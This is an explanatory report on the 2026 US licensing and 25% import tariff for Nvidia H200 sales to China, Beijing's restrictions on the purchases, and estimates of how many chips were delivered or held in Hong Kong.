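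A chip traveling from Taiwan to China would not normally enter the United States, but the BIS rule requires testing there and keeps direct shipments from Taiwan under a presumption of denial. The testing must take place in US "customs territory". Customs law generally treats foreign trade zones as outside that territory, and companies can often avoid a duty by keeping goods in one. The wording therefore appears to prevent companies from using these zones to avoid the tariff.

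A tariff can raise less than a revenue share at the same rate, because customs officials charge 25% of a chip's value when it enters the United States. That value may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

The tariff may not cover every H200. Nvidia's lower-power version, the H200 NVL, has a TPP of 13,364 based on its published speed, below the 14,000 at which the tariff's lower band begins. Customs officials might still charge the duty by treating both versions as the same circuit and using the higher speed.

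### Why the government used an import tariff

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state, and ECRA, the export control law, forbids fees "in connection with" a license application. A direct charge on the exports or the licenses would have conflicted with one or both.

The security review was meant to get around the constitutional ban on export taxes, according to *AI Chips for China*, an article on the German technology site heise online that summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. In *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax*, Fritz (2026) wrote that the arrangement has nearly the same economic effect as an export tax but a different legal form. Fritz, who runs the organization behind the trade monitor Global Trade Alert, was unsure whether officials had planned it that way.

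The timing suggests they had. Trump announced the 25% charge on December 8, two weeks before the Commerce Secretary delivered the findings that the tariff relies on. The licensing rule and the tariff took effect on the same day.

### The legal objections

One objection is that Section 232 does not authorize this tariff. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, gave the president no power to impose tariffs, but it noted that Section 232 does authorize duties, so the dispute is about how Trump used Section 232. The Congressional Research Service points out that taxing chips that enter the country only for a government-required test has little to do with reducing dependence on foreign chips. The law allows the president to impose tariffs to adjust imports, but the service suggests that the administration may have been "adjusting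 imports to impose tariffs".

The duty may also conflict with ECRA's ban on fees. Dong argues that the duty is the price of a license and that the government has only changed where it collects the money. Trump's comments on the earlier H20 deal support this argument, because he said that if he approved the licenses, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive "to pay us as a country something". But the ban refers specifically to the "submission, processing, or consideration" of an application, and an import duty is at least formally separate from all three. No court appears to have decided how broadly to read the ban.

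The Export Clause may be the most serious obstacle, because Congress could rewrite Section 232 or ECRA but cannot authorize an export tax. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports because both burdened the process of exporting. It has allowed general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole net income. The H200 duty resembles the taxes the Court struck down if, in practice, it applies only to chips on their way to China.

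The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in its criticism of the H20 deal that the government can charge exporters a "user fee" for a service. But the fee has to reflect the service provided, and a 25% duty rises with the price of the chip even though the cost of testing it stays the same.

### The case for the tariff

In the proclamation, the administration defends the tariff by arguing that reliance on foreign chips endangers national security and that the tariff will encourage companies to manufacture in the United States. The Congressional Research Service lists other arguments supporters could make. The duty might apply to some chips that stay in the country, and it would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China. In that case it would be neither a tax on exports as such nor a fee for a license. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on Section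 232, although a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright*, may have weakened that tradition.

The proclamation gives some support to the claim that the duty might apply to chips that stay in the United States. It defines a "U.S. data center" as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so chips for a smaller site could face the duty unless they fit another exemption. The point about American-made chips is weaker for now. Fritz wrote in January that the United States had no capacity to make the H200 or the MI325X.

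The government has a reasonable argument about the form of the charge but a poor one about its purpose. A court that looked mainly at practical effects, as the Supreme Court has often done in tax cases, could well rule against the government.

A case may never get that far. Nvidia pays the duty, but if it sued and won, the government could respond by refusing the licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026 to get its records, not to cancel the arrangement.

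Dong argues that many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, American cloud companies and AI developers that compete with the Chinese buyers. Because their harm comes from the licenses rather than the tariff, they would have to persuade a court that the government would not have granted the licenses without the payments. A state such as California has a simpler claim, because a charge that reduces Nvidia's profit also reduces the state's tax revenue. But the state could claim little while few chips were shipping.

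### One chip's route from Taiwan to China

Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 to Tencent for an assumed price of $30,000, and customs officials value it at the same amount. The table shows what happens to the chip, in a simplified order.

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| License | BIS approves Tencent as a buyer, up to a set number of chips | Washington |
| Order | Tencent decides to buy, if Chinese officials don't discourage it | Beijing |
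| Manufacture | TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan | Neither directly |
| Entry to the United States | Customs collects 25% of $30,000, or $7,500 | Washington |
| Testing | A laboratory tests a sample from the batch, and Nvidia sends BIS the result | Washington sets the terms |
| Export | The chip leaves for Hong Kong or the mainland under the license | Washington |
| Import | Mainland customs officers admit the chip or turn it away | Beijing |
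| Use | Tencent installs the chip and must keep prohibited users off it | Washington sets the terms, but Beijing controls access to the site |

If Nvidia absorbs the 25% tariff on a $30,000 chip, it keeps $22,500. To keep the full $30,000, it would have to raise the price by a third, to $40,000, because the duty would rise with the price to $10,000. If customs officials valued the chip at only $20,000 on entry, the duty would be $5,000, or about 17% of the $30,000 sale price. At $7,500 each, the duty on all 579,868 approved H200s would total about $4.3 billion, but the government collects nothing on chips that never enter the United States.

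Beijing controls imports separately from the US license. By August it was issuing its own import licenses case by case, and most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James. Nvidia could therefore pay a $7,500 tariff on a chip that then sat in a Hong Kong warehouse. The tariff is due when the chip enters the United States, before mainland customs officers decide whether to admit it, and the proclamation allows no refund on re-export.

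## Why had no H200s been delivered by May 2026?

By April 2026 the main obstacle was the Chinese government. US licensing had caused much of the delay in January and February, but by mid-March Washington had licensed many buyers and Nvidia had orders from them. Chinese companies later told Nvidia that they could not complete the purchases, and a source told Reuters that they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials gave no public reason for that guidance, so their motives are less clear.

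### January: a near-ban, then conditional permission

Chinese companies seemed eager to buy at the end of 2025. Sources said in December that the companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock, according to *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Those orders would have been worth at least $54 billion, more than the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated for China's whole AI chip market in 2026. In January Huang told reporters at the CES trade show that he was still waiting to see purchase orders, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so the December figure probably counted requests rather than firm commitments.

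Beijing began to discourage purchases before the new US rule came out. *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) reported on January 8 that officials had asked some technology companies to halt their orders. On January 13, the day BIS announced its rule, officials called companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week customs authorities told customs agents, who handle clearance for importers, that the chips could not enter China. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now". Officials were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development. They did not say whether the measures were temporary, and it was unclear whether existing orders were affected.

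By the end of January, Beijing seemed to have softened its position. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had received permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, which cites four people familiar with the matter. The AI developer DeepSeek had also received permission, according to Aaj TV's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2026), another republished Reuters story. Huang said in Taipei on January 29 that Nvidia had not received this information and that he believed China was still finalizing the license.

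The permission came with conditions that officials had not settled. One they had discussed would require companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips along with their H200s. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) that the government had already set the ratio of Nvidia to Chinese chips at 70:30. If the ratio counts chips rather than money, a company that bought 75,000 H200s would also have had to buy about 32,000 Chinese chips.

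The Chinese figure was also far higher than the US licenses allowed. By May 11, BIS had approved 75,000 H200s for each of the three large companies, or 225,000 in total, so at least 175,000 of the chips that Beijing was reportedly ready to admit had no US license. Even if Beijing had followed through in full, these companies could have received only 225,000 chips under those licenses.

### Huang's and Lutnick's accounts

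The US granted the first license in February, and Nvidia said in a filing that the license covered only "small amounts" for particular customers. On February 24, David Peters, who leads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the chips for the Chinese market.

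Three weeks later Huang was much more optimistic. "We've been licensed for many customers in China for H200," he told reporters on March 17 at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. He said many customers had sent purchase orders and Nvidia was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Huang also told CNBC that Nvidia now had clearance from both governments, Freifeld, Cherney and Mo reported for Reuters. A source told them that Beijing had granted licenses for many customers. Nvidia had told one Chinese company it could place orders, but a source there did not know whether the Chinese government had given final approval.

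Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different account at a Senate Appropriations hearing on April 22. He said Chinese companies had not bought any advanced chips "as of today", according to The Star's *China bought zero H200 chips ‘as of today’, says Lutnick* (2026). He told Senator Chris Coons that Chinese cloud companies wanted the H200 but the central government "has not let them, as of yet, buy the chips". He said Beijing was trying to keep investment focused on its own industry. Lutnick called this his "understanding", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026), so he may not have had direct knowledge of the Chinese decision.

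Coons later wrote to Lutnick that his testimony appeared to contradict Huang's comments, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026). The two accounts agree on more than the letter suggests:

| Question | Huang, March 17 | Lutnick, April 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Had Washington licensed sales? | Yes, for many customers | Yes |
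| Had Chinese companies ordered chips? | Yes, many had | He said that they had not bought any |
| Had Beijing given permission? | Yes, according to CNBC | No |
| Had Nvidia delivered any chips? | No, it was restarting production | No |

The disagreement over orders is mostly about the difference between an order and a sale. A purchase order is a request that the supplier still has to fill, so Nvidia could have had many orders in March without having sold any chips by April.

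Huang's and Lutnick's accounts of Beijing's decision are harder to reconcile. Huang did not specify at the press conference which government had licensed the customers. CNBC's report and the unnamed Reuters source said that both had. Beijing may have given permission and then withdrawn it, in which case Huang would have been right in March and Lutnick in April. Nvidia received orders, but Chinese companies later told it that they could not fulfill the purchases, according to the Miami Herald's *China will open its market to AI chips from US*, a republished Bloomberg story from May 18.

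The other possibility is that Beijing's permission was never final. Officials were still working on the conditions at the end of January, and the source at the Chinese company had doubts even on the day Huang spoke. This fits Lutnick's words better, because "as of yet" implies that Beijing had never let the companies buy. *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), a New York Times story republished by ABS News Service, also reports that the Chinese government had yet to allow any purchases. Most likely, some ministries gave conditional permission, Nvidia treated it as enough to start taking orders, and the government then stopped the purchases before any chips shipped.

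### Was it Beijing, Washington or the buyers?

The delay could have come from the Chinese government, from US terms or from the buyers themselves. If one of these was the main cause, the events of early 2026 should have followed a particular pattern:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Beijing blocked the purchases | Companies with US licenses place orders but cannot complete them. Chips start to move when Chinese officials relent. |
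| US terms made the purchases slow or unattractive | BIS issues few licenses, or Nvidia and its customers reject the conditions. Chips start to move soon after BIS grants licenses on terms they accept. |
| Buyers hesitated | Companies order few chips even when both governments would allow it, and choose Chinese chips without pressure. |

US terms were a serious obstacle until about the end of February. Early that month, a US national security review was holding up sales, according to *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report. Chinese customers were not ordering because they did not know whether they would get licenses or on what conditions. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* that the US government had been ready for about two weeks to license a sale to ByteDance, but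 that Nvidia had not accepted the government's know-your-customer requirement as drafted.

Staffing may have slowed the licenses further. *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was reviewing each application himself. The Information reported that Kessler rushed staff, but his own reviews could still have delayed the licenses.

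These problems do not explain why no H200s were delivered in April and May. Chinese companies placed orders in March even though the main US conditions and the 25% tariff had been public for two months. By May 11 BIS had approved 579,868 H200s, and Nvidia had shipped none of them. If US terms had still been the main problem, at least a few of those chips should have shipped.

The US government may still have contributed indirectly, if the Chinese guidance was partly a reaction to something it did after the orders came in. A source told Reuters in May that changes on the US side had partly triggered the shift in China, but it was unclear what had changed, so it is hard to give the claim much weight.

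There is little evidence that the buyers themselves were reluctant. The H200 has roughly six times the performance of the H20, the best Nvidia chip they could previously buy legally, and The Standard described it as far more efficient than Huawei's Ascend 910C for training large models. Tom's Hardware reported that some Chinese companies were considering buying H200s on the black market, a risk they would be unlikely to consider if they did not want the chips.

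Buyers did hold back at times, but in response to government conditions. In late January, a source said that customers with permission to buy were not placing orders because the licenses were too restrictive, and in early February customers were waiting for US terms. DeepSeek announced shortly before the May summit that its latest model was optimized for Huawei chips, but it had also received permission to buy H200s in January, which suggests that it wanted both.

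The evidence that Beijing blocked the purchases is stronger and does not depend on American officials. Lutnick had a reason to blame China, since he was answering senators who feared that the chips would help its military. But people familiar with the orders gave Reuters and Bloomberg a similar account, and Reuters had reported the instructions to customs agents in January. Beijing had also stopped sales of the H20 the previous August, after Washington had allowed them. Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* reports that in July 2026 Beijing was planning to permit some purchases because of a chip shortage. Small deliveries followed.

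US terms probably caused most of the delay up to late February, and Chinese government pressure most of it after mid-March. Between those dates, Beijing's unsettled conditions and the unfinished US licenses both held up sales, and buyers had little reason to commit.

### How Beijing controls the imports

No single Chinese agency appears to decide whether an H200 can enter the country. The reporting on the H200 and the H20 points to five:

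| Agency | Its part in the Nvidia case |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Gave companies permission to buy |
| Ministry of Commerce | Gave companies permission to buy |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner | Decided what conditions to attach |
| General Administration of Customs | Told agents that the chips could not enter |
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Questioned Nvidia about the security of the H20 |

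Dividing the work this way makes conflicting reports more likely. By January 30, the industry and commerce ministries had granted permission to four companies, but the state planner was still deciding on the conditions. Any of these companies could truthfully have told Nvidia that it had permission, even though customs officers would have turned its chips away.

Officials applied much of the pressure privately, calling companies to meetings and telling them what to do, apparently without publishing a rule. This let Beijing tighten or loosen its policy quickly and make exceptions. It also made the policy hard to challenge, because a company could not point to a written standard that its order met. The phrase "unless necessary", for example, let officials decide what was necessary.

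### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials said very little in public about the H200. When a reporter asked on January 29 whether China had let in the first batch, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun suggested that the reporter ask the relevant authorities, according to Wallstreetcn's *China has approved the import of the first batch of NVIDIA H200* (2026). The industry ministry and the state planner did not respond to Reuters' questions in January or May. Beijing's motives therefore have to be inferred from its regulations, its earlier statements about Nvidia and the form its restrictions took.

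#### Demand for Chinese chipmakers

The best-supported motive is protecting demand for domestic chips. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers need revenue from large customers to develop better products, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are among the largest. If those companies could buy H200s freely, they would have less reason to buy Chinese chips or adapt their software to them.

American officials gave this explanation repeatedly, but the restrictions are better evidence for it. Requiring companies to buy Chinese chips along with each batch of H200s guarantees sales for domestic suppliers, but would do nothing about a security flaw in an Nvidia chip. Telling companies to buy H200s only when necessary has a similar effect, because it saves them for work that domestic chips cannot do well.

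Beijing also had a reason to allow some imports. Chinese internet companies were spending billions of dollars on data centers to compete with American AI developers such as OpenAI, and a complete ban would have slowed them down. This may explain why the government swung between a near-ban and conditional permission within a month.

#### Fear of another cutoff

Chinese companies had recently seen Washington restrict the H20 and then reverse itself within about three months. BIS could cut off a company that relied on the H200 just as suddenly.

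Two regulations that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in April suggest that the government was worried about this kind of dependence. Premier Li Qiang signed the one on industrial and supply-chain security, which took effect on April 7, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on industrial, supply chain security* (2026). The regulation sets up a system for 15 government departments, including all five agencies in the table above, to work together on supply-chain risks.

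*China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, includes a full translation of the regulations. Article 9 directs officials to monitor whether the supply of important technologies and equipment is stable. Article 12 directs companies to make sure that their core technologies and information systems are "safe and controllable". It is difficult to describe a chip that way if a foreign government can cut off its supply. Yicai's *China Rolls Out First Rules on Industrial, Supply Chain Security* listed integrated circuits among the sectors that face technological bottlenecks.

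But the regulation does not prohibit companies from buying foreign chips. Article 4 encourages them to use "diversified supply channels", which a company could cite as a reason to buy from both Nvidia and Huawei. The strictest provisions apply to critical sectors on a list that the government had not yet drawn up.

The other regulation, which took effect on April 13, targets foreign laws that, in China's view, reach improperly beyond their own borders. *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Debevoise, explains that the Ministry of Justice can identify a foreign measure as unlawful, after which nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Chinese companies can apply for a waiver. A company that is harmed can sue anyone who complied with the measure, and the government can put foreign companies on a new "Malicious Entity List", with penalties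 that include asset freezes and trade bans.

This could conflict directly with the H200 licenses. The US rule requires Nvidia to report a buyer's intended remote users and describe how the buyer screens its customers. If the Ministry of Justice found these requirements unlawful, a Chinese buyer could break Chinese law by supplying the information, but could not meet the US conditions without it. The ministry does not appear to have made such a finding about the H200.

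Article 15 of the supply-chain regulation also lets the Chinese government investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese customers. Debevoise noted that Beijing could use it against companies that refuse to sell because of foreign export controls. If Washington revoked a license and Nvidia canceled its deliveries to comply, it would risk a Chinese investigation. The Ministry of Commerce issued detailed procedures for such investigations on June 24, according to Akin Gump's *China’s Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026).

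An unnamed source told Reuters that two recent State Council regulations had prompted a government-wide effort to find and remove foreign dependencies in critical technology, and that this had increased scrutiny of the H200. The evidence that the regulations affected H200 orders comes from this one source, but the timing is plausible. Li signed the supply-chain regulation on March 31, two weeks after Huang announced the orders, and both regulations were in force when Lutnick testified. The regulations cannot explain the instructions that officials gave in January, so they probably reinforced an existing policy.

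#### Suspicion of hidden functions

China had raised security concerns about Nvidia's chips before the H200 became available. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over fears that the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). The agency told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. Nvidia replied that its chips had none.

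Chinese officials also worried that someone might tamper with the H200s or add hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, Reuters reported. The US government used this route to collect its 25%, which may have made the chips harder to sell.

Security was probably not the deciding concern, though. If Chinese officials had believed that the H200 contained a remote off switch, they would have had little reason to let the country's largest internet companies install 400,000 of them. Officials may instead have considered the risk acceptable for a limited number of chips but not for most of the country's computing power, which would fit the evidence better.

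#### Bargaining with Washington

Beijing may also have held back the purchases to win concessions from Washington. Reva Goujon, an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, said in January that Beijing wanted larger concessions on technology controls when Trump visited China, according to DW (2026). Chris McGuire, the former US official who later criticized the licenses, said that Beijing saw Washington as eager to sell AI chips and thought it could use that eagerness to win concessions on export licensing.

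A bargaining motive would explain why officials avoided a formal ban, which would have been harder to trade away. But if it had been the main motive, the Trump–Xi summit in May would have been the natural time for a deal, and neither government announced one.

### The May summit

Trump met Xi in Beijing on May 14 and 15. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had told Congress in April that the talks would focus on "non-sensitive goods", which made a deal on AI chips seem unlikely. The White House also left Huang off its original list of executives for the trip. People familiar with the discussions told Semafor that Huang and Trump had discussed how Huang's presence might invite unwanted scrutiny, and that staying home would have avoided "awkward conversations" about chip sales.

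Trump changed his mind on May 12. He called Huang that morning after seeing reports that Huang wasn't coming, according to Semafor's source, and Huang flew to Alaska to meet Air Force One. He boarded during a refueling stop, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang joins Trump on Air Force One* (2026). Nvidia said he was attending at Trump's invitation "to support America and the administration's goals".

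The account of Trump's phone call suggests that he invited Nvidia's chief executive late in reaction to news coverage. Investors and critics of the chip sales speculated that the late invitation meant a breakthrough was near, but if the two governments had already prepared an H200 agreement, the White House would probably have included the chief executive from the start.

American officials gave differing accounts of the talks. Greer told Bloomberg Television, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). He said buying the H200 would be "a sovereign decision for China". Trump told reporters on the flight home that the H200 "did come up, and I think something could happen on that". He said China had not allowed the purchases "because they chose not to, they want to develop their own".

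Both accounts could be accurate, because export controls are US limits on what Nvidia can sell, while Trump was talking about whether Beijing lets companies buy the chips. Bloomberg also published Greer's comments at 8:13 a.m. Beijing time on May 15, before the second day of talks had finished, so the leaders could have discussed the H200 later that day.

At a press conference on May 15, a New York Times reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the leaders had discussed export controls, particularly on semiconductors. Guo replied that China had often made clear "its principled position on U.S. export of chips to China" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, 2026). He didn't mention the H200 or say whether Chinese companies could buy it.

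According to a more positive analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the summit appeared to mark the start of a shift in US policy from blanket restriction to selective, conditional approval. But BIS had already made that change in January, and deliveries in May depended on whether China would let the chips in.

Huang said on May 18 that he had not discussed the H200 directly with Chinese officials, although the subject had come up between the two governments. He told Bloomberg Television that Beijing had to choose how far to protect its domestic market. He expected the market to open over time, but Nvidia had assumed no AI chip sales in China in its financial forecasts. On May 22, a week after the summit, Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reported that the company still did not know whether any sales would go ahead.

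## How many H200s have reached China since May 2026?

Mainland China had let in at least 20,000 H200s by mid-August 2026, and probably 30,000 to 60,000 by early November. Judging by its revenue, Nvidia sold about 90,000 to China between late July and late October, so some of those chips had probably not reached the mainland. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, far more than Nvidia's revenue can account for. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping.

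Neither government appears to have published a count of the chips shipped or imported since May. The estimates rely on unnamed sources and on dividing Nvidia's revenue by a likely price.

### The first shipments

The licensing records for May 11 list the approved chips as not shipped. By mid-July, a few had shipped. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne. He gave no number in public, but said the Commerce Department had sent Congress a confidential list of applications and their status.

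Kessler's statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Quaggin reported that it also covered "H200s and equivalents", which presumably includes AMD's MI325X. If Kessler was right, Hong Kong had no large stock of licensed chips in mid-July, and any reported there later must have arrived after that.

Kessler had an incentive to give a low number, because he was defending the licenses to lawmakers who disliked them. But he was also in a good position to know the number, since his agency issues the licenses and can ask exporters for their records.

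Approvals were growing faster than shipments. On the day Kessler testified, Reuters reported that three Chinese firms, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, had received US permission to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips.

### Small batches for the mainland

Beijing began to relax its restrictions in July. The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. The total could be fewer than 200,000 chips, according to a summary in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. In January, Beijing was reportedly ready to let just three companies buy more than 400,000.

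Officials wanted the companies to turn to Chinese chips first for inference. This would be hard to enforce because an H200 bought for training can also run a finished model. Officials would have to inspect data centers or trust what companies told them.

The first sizable deliveries followed within weeks. On August 18 the Financial Times, citing two people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. A few other technology companies could soon get similar amounts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that China's state planner had to approve each purchase.

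For each company, 10,000 chips was about 13% of the 75,000 H200s the US had approved by May, or 10% of the 100,000 limit reported in August.

In early November, one person told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months. If "several" means between three and six, the total was about 30,000 to 60,000. These companies presumably include ByteDance and Tencent, so adding their 20,000 from August would count those chips twice. Even 60,000 would be less than a third of the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly considering in July.

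### Why most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland

Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, to support domestic chipmakers. Regulators told the companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

In principle, a company could install its H200s in a Hong Kong data center and let engineers on the mainland use them over the internet. It would get the computing power without importing the chips. This would make little difference to the US government, because the license conditions on remote users would apply in Hong Kong too.

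Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so a company with 100,000 of them would need up to 70 megawatts, and running 600,000 would take up to 420 megawatts. Other server parts and cooling would add to those totals. Permission to ship to Hong Kong was therefore much less useful than permission to import, because a company could take delivery of its chips there and still have nowhere to use most of them.

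### The reported stock in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let in some chips but had not approved large-volume imports. Nvidia, the Hong Kong government, China's industry ministry and state planner, and four of the Chinese technology companies did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

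The Financial Times had reported a similar stock in August, when it said Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. The chips in Hong Kong may be mostly the same ones, but the November report didn't name their owner. Ownership matters for Nvidia's revenue because a company generally books a sale only when the customer takes control of the goods.

### Nvidia's revenue from China

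On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that licensed sales of Hopper data-center products to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This is the most reliable figure available for the period after May, because it comes from the seller and a public company can face legal action for misleading investors.

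The licensed sales to China were about 40 times what Nvidia had earned under its H20 licenses, and about half of what it had made from the H20 in the quarter before Washington restricted that chip. They made up only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

The sales also exceeded Nvidia's forecast. In August, Nvidia (2026) forecast total revenue of about $108 billion, assuming no data-center computing revenue from China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and the Chinese sales accounted for nearly a third of the difference.

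Nvidia did not say how many chips the $2.4 billion covered, and it publishes no price for the H200 in China. The best available price is $27,000 per chip, which sources gave Reuters in December 2025 when describing the first Chinese orders. The table below shows how the estimated number of chips changes with the price.

| Assumed price per chip | Reason for the assumption | Chips sold for $2.4 billion |
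|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | A discount of about a quarter | 120,000 |
| $27,000 | The price reported in December 2025 | 89,000 |
| $36,000 | The December price, raised by a third to cover the 25% tariff | 67,000 |

The true number could be lower than these estimates because "Hopper data center products" may include circuit boards and other equipment as well as chips. The category could also include some H20s, though Chinese companies had little reason to buy them once they could get the H200.

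If Nvidia sold about 89,000 chips and 30,000 to 60,000 reached the mainland, roughly 30,000 to 60,000 were still in Hong Kong or on their way. That fits the reports that Beijing was letting small batches in and directing the rest to Hong Kong.

### Why the Hong Kong figure does not fit

The following table puts the main figures side by side.

| Date in 2026 | Number of H200s | What the number counts | Who gave it |
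|---|---|---|---|
| May 11 | 579,868 | Approved by the US | BIS records |
| May 11 | None | Shipped under those licenses | BIS records |
| July 14 | "Very few" | Shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong | Jeffrey Kessler |
| August 18 | About 20,000 | Imported by ByteDance and Tencent | Two people, to the Financial Times |
| August 18 | About 500,000 | Held by Nvidia | Financial Times |
| July 27 to October 25 | About 89,000 | Sold to China | Estimate from Nvidia's revenue |
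| Early November | Probably 30,000 to 60,000 | Imported by several companies | Estimate from one person's account to Reuters |
| Early November | About 600,000 | In Hong Kong | Two people, to Reuters |

At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would have brought Nvidia about $16 billion, but it reported $2.4 billion. That would be only $4,000 per chip, and Nvidia had no reason to sell H200s that cheaply when Chinese companies wanted more than they could get.

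Nvidia also could not have sold most of them in another quarter. Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before mid-July. Nvidia could have made some sales between October 25 and the Reuters report, but those would count toward the following quarter. Kress said Nvidia's forecast for that quarter included no licensed Hopper products.

Nvidia may still have owned most of the stock, which would explain the missing revenue and match the August report that it was holding about 500,000 chips. Nvidia's accounts are also consistent with this. Its inventories rose from $21.4 billion in January to $39.7 billion on October 25, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026). Companies normally value unsold goods at cost. Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of its revenue, so a $27,000 chip might cost it about $6,750, and 600,000 of them would add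 about $4 billion to its inventories. The increase doesn't prove that Nvidia had the chips, because the company was also starting to ship Vera Rubin, its newest generation of AI hardware, and would have needed stock for that.

This explanation does not easily account for the chips' location. Nvidia would have had to pay the non-refundable 25% tariff on every chip before sending it to Hong Kong. For 600,000 chips, the tariff would come to about $4 billion if customs officials valued them at $27,000 each, or about $1 billion if they used the estimated cost. Nvidia would have paid this on chips it had not sold and that Beijing might never admit. It would have been cheaper to leave them in Taiwan until a customer could take them.

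The licensing limits are another reason to doubt the figure of 600,000. If that many chips were in Hong Kong and at least 30,000 more were on the mainland, Nvidia would have shipped at least 630,000, about 50,000 more than BIS had approved by May 11. BIS did license more buyers after that date and may have raised the limit per buyer, so the total is possible. But Nvidia would have had to use nearly all its licenses within four months of Kessler's testimony. After the House committee released the licensing records in November, Nvidia referred to the "few shipments" it had made, which is hard to reconcile with more than half a million chips.

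The sources may also have been describing the number of H200s approved for sale rather than chips in a warehouse. BIS had approved 579,868 by May, which rounds to 600,000. Someone who knew how many chips Chinese companies were allowed to receive, and that Beijing was directing them to Hong Kong, could have combined the two facts. The approved total was not yet public when Reuters published its story, but people involved in the sales could have known it.

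Nvidia probably had several hundred thousand H200s made for China that it could not deliver, since two news organizations reported a stock of about that size three months apart. It is much less certain that all of them were in Hong Kong. An estimate of the chips China has received should not include the 600,000 unless shipping or customs records confirm it.

### Prices on the unofficial market

Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had also shipped small quantities of H200s to the mainland by indirect routes, but they did not say how many.

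It is hard to tell whether the other figures already include these chips. If a dealer moved licensed chips from Hong Kong to the mainland without Beijing's permission, Nvidia's $2.4 billion would include their sale. If a dealer bought them in another country, Nvidia would have recorded the sale there, and the chips would add to China's total but not to Nvidia's licensed revenue.

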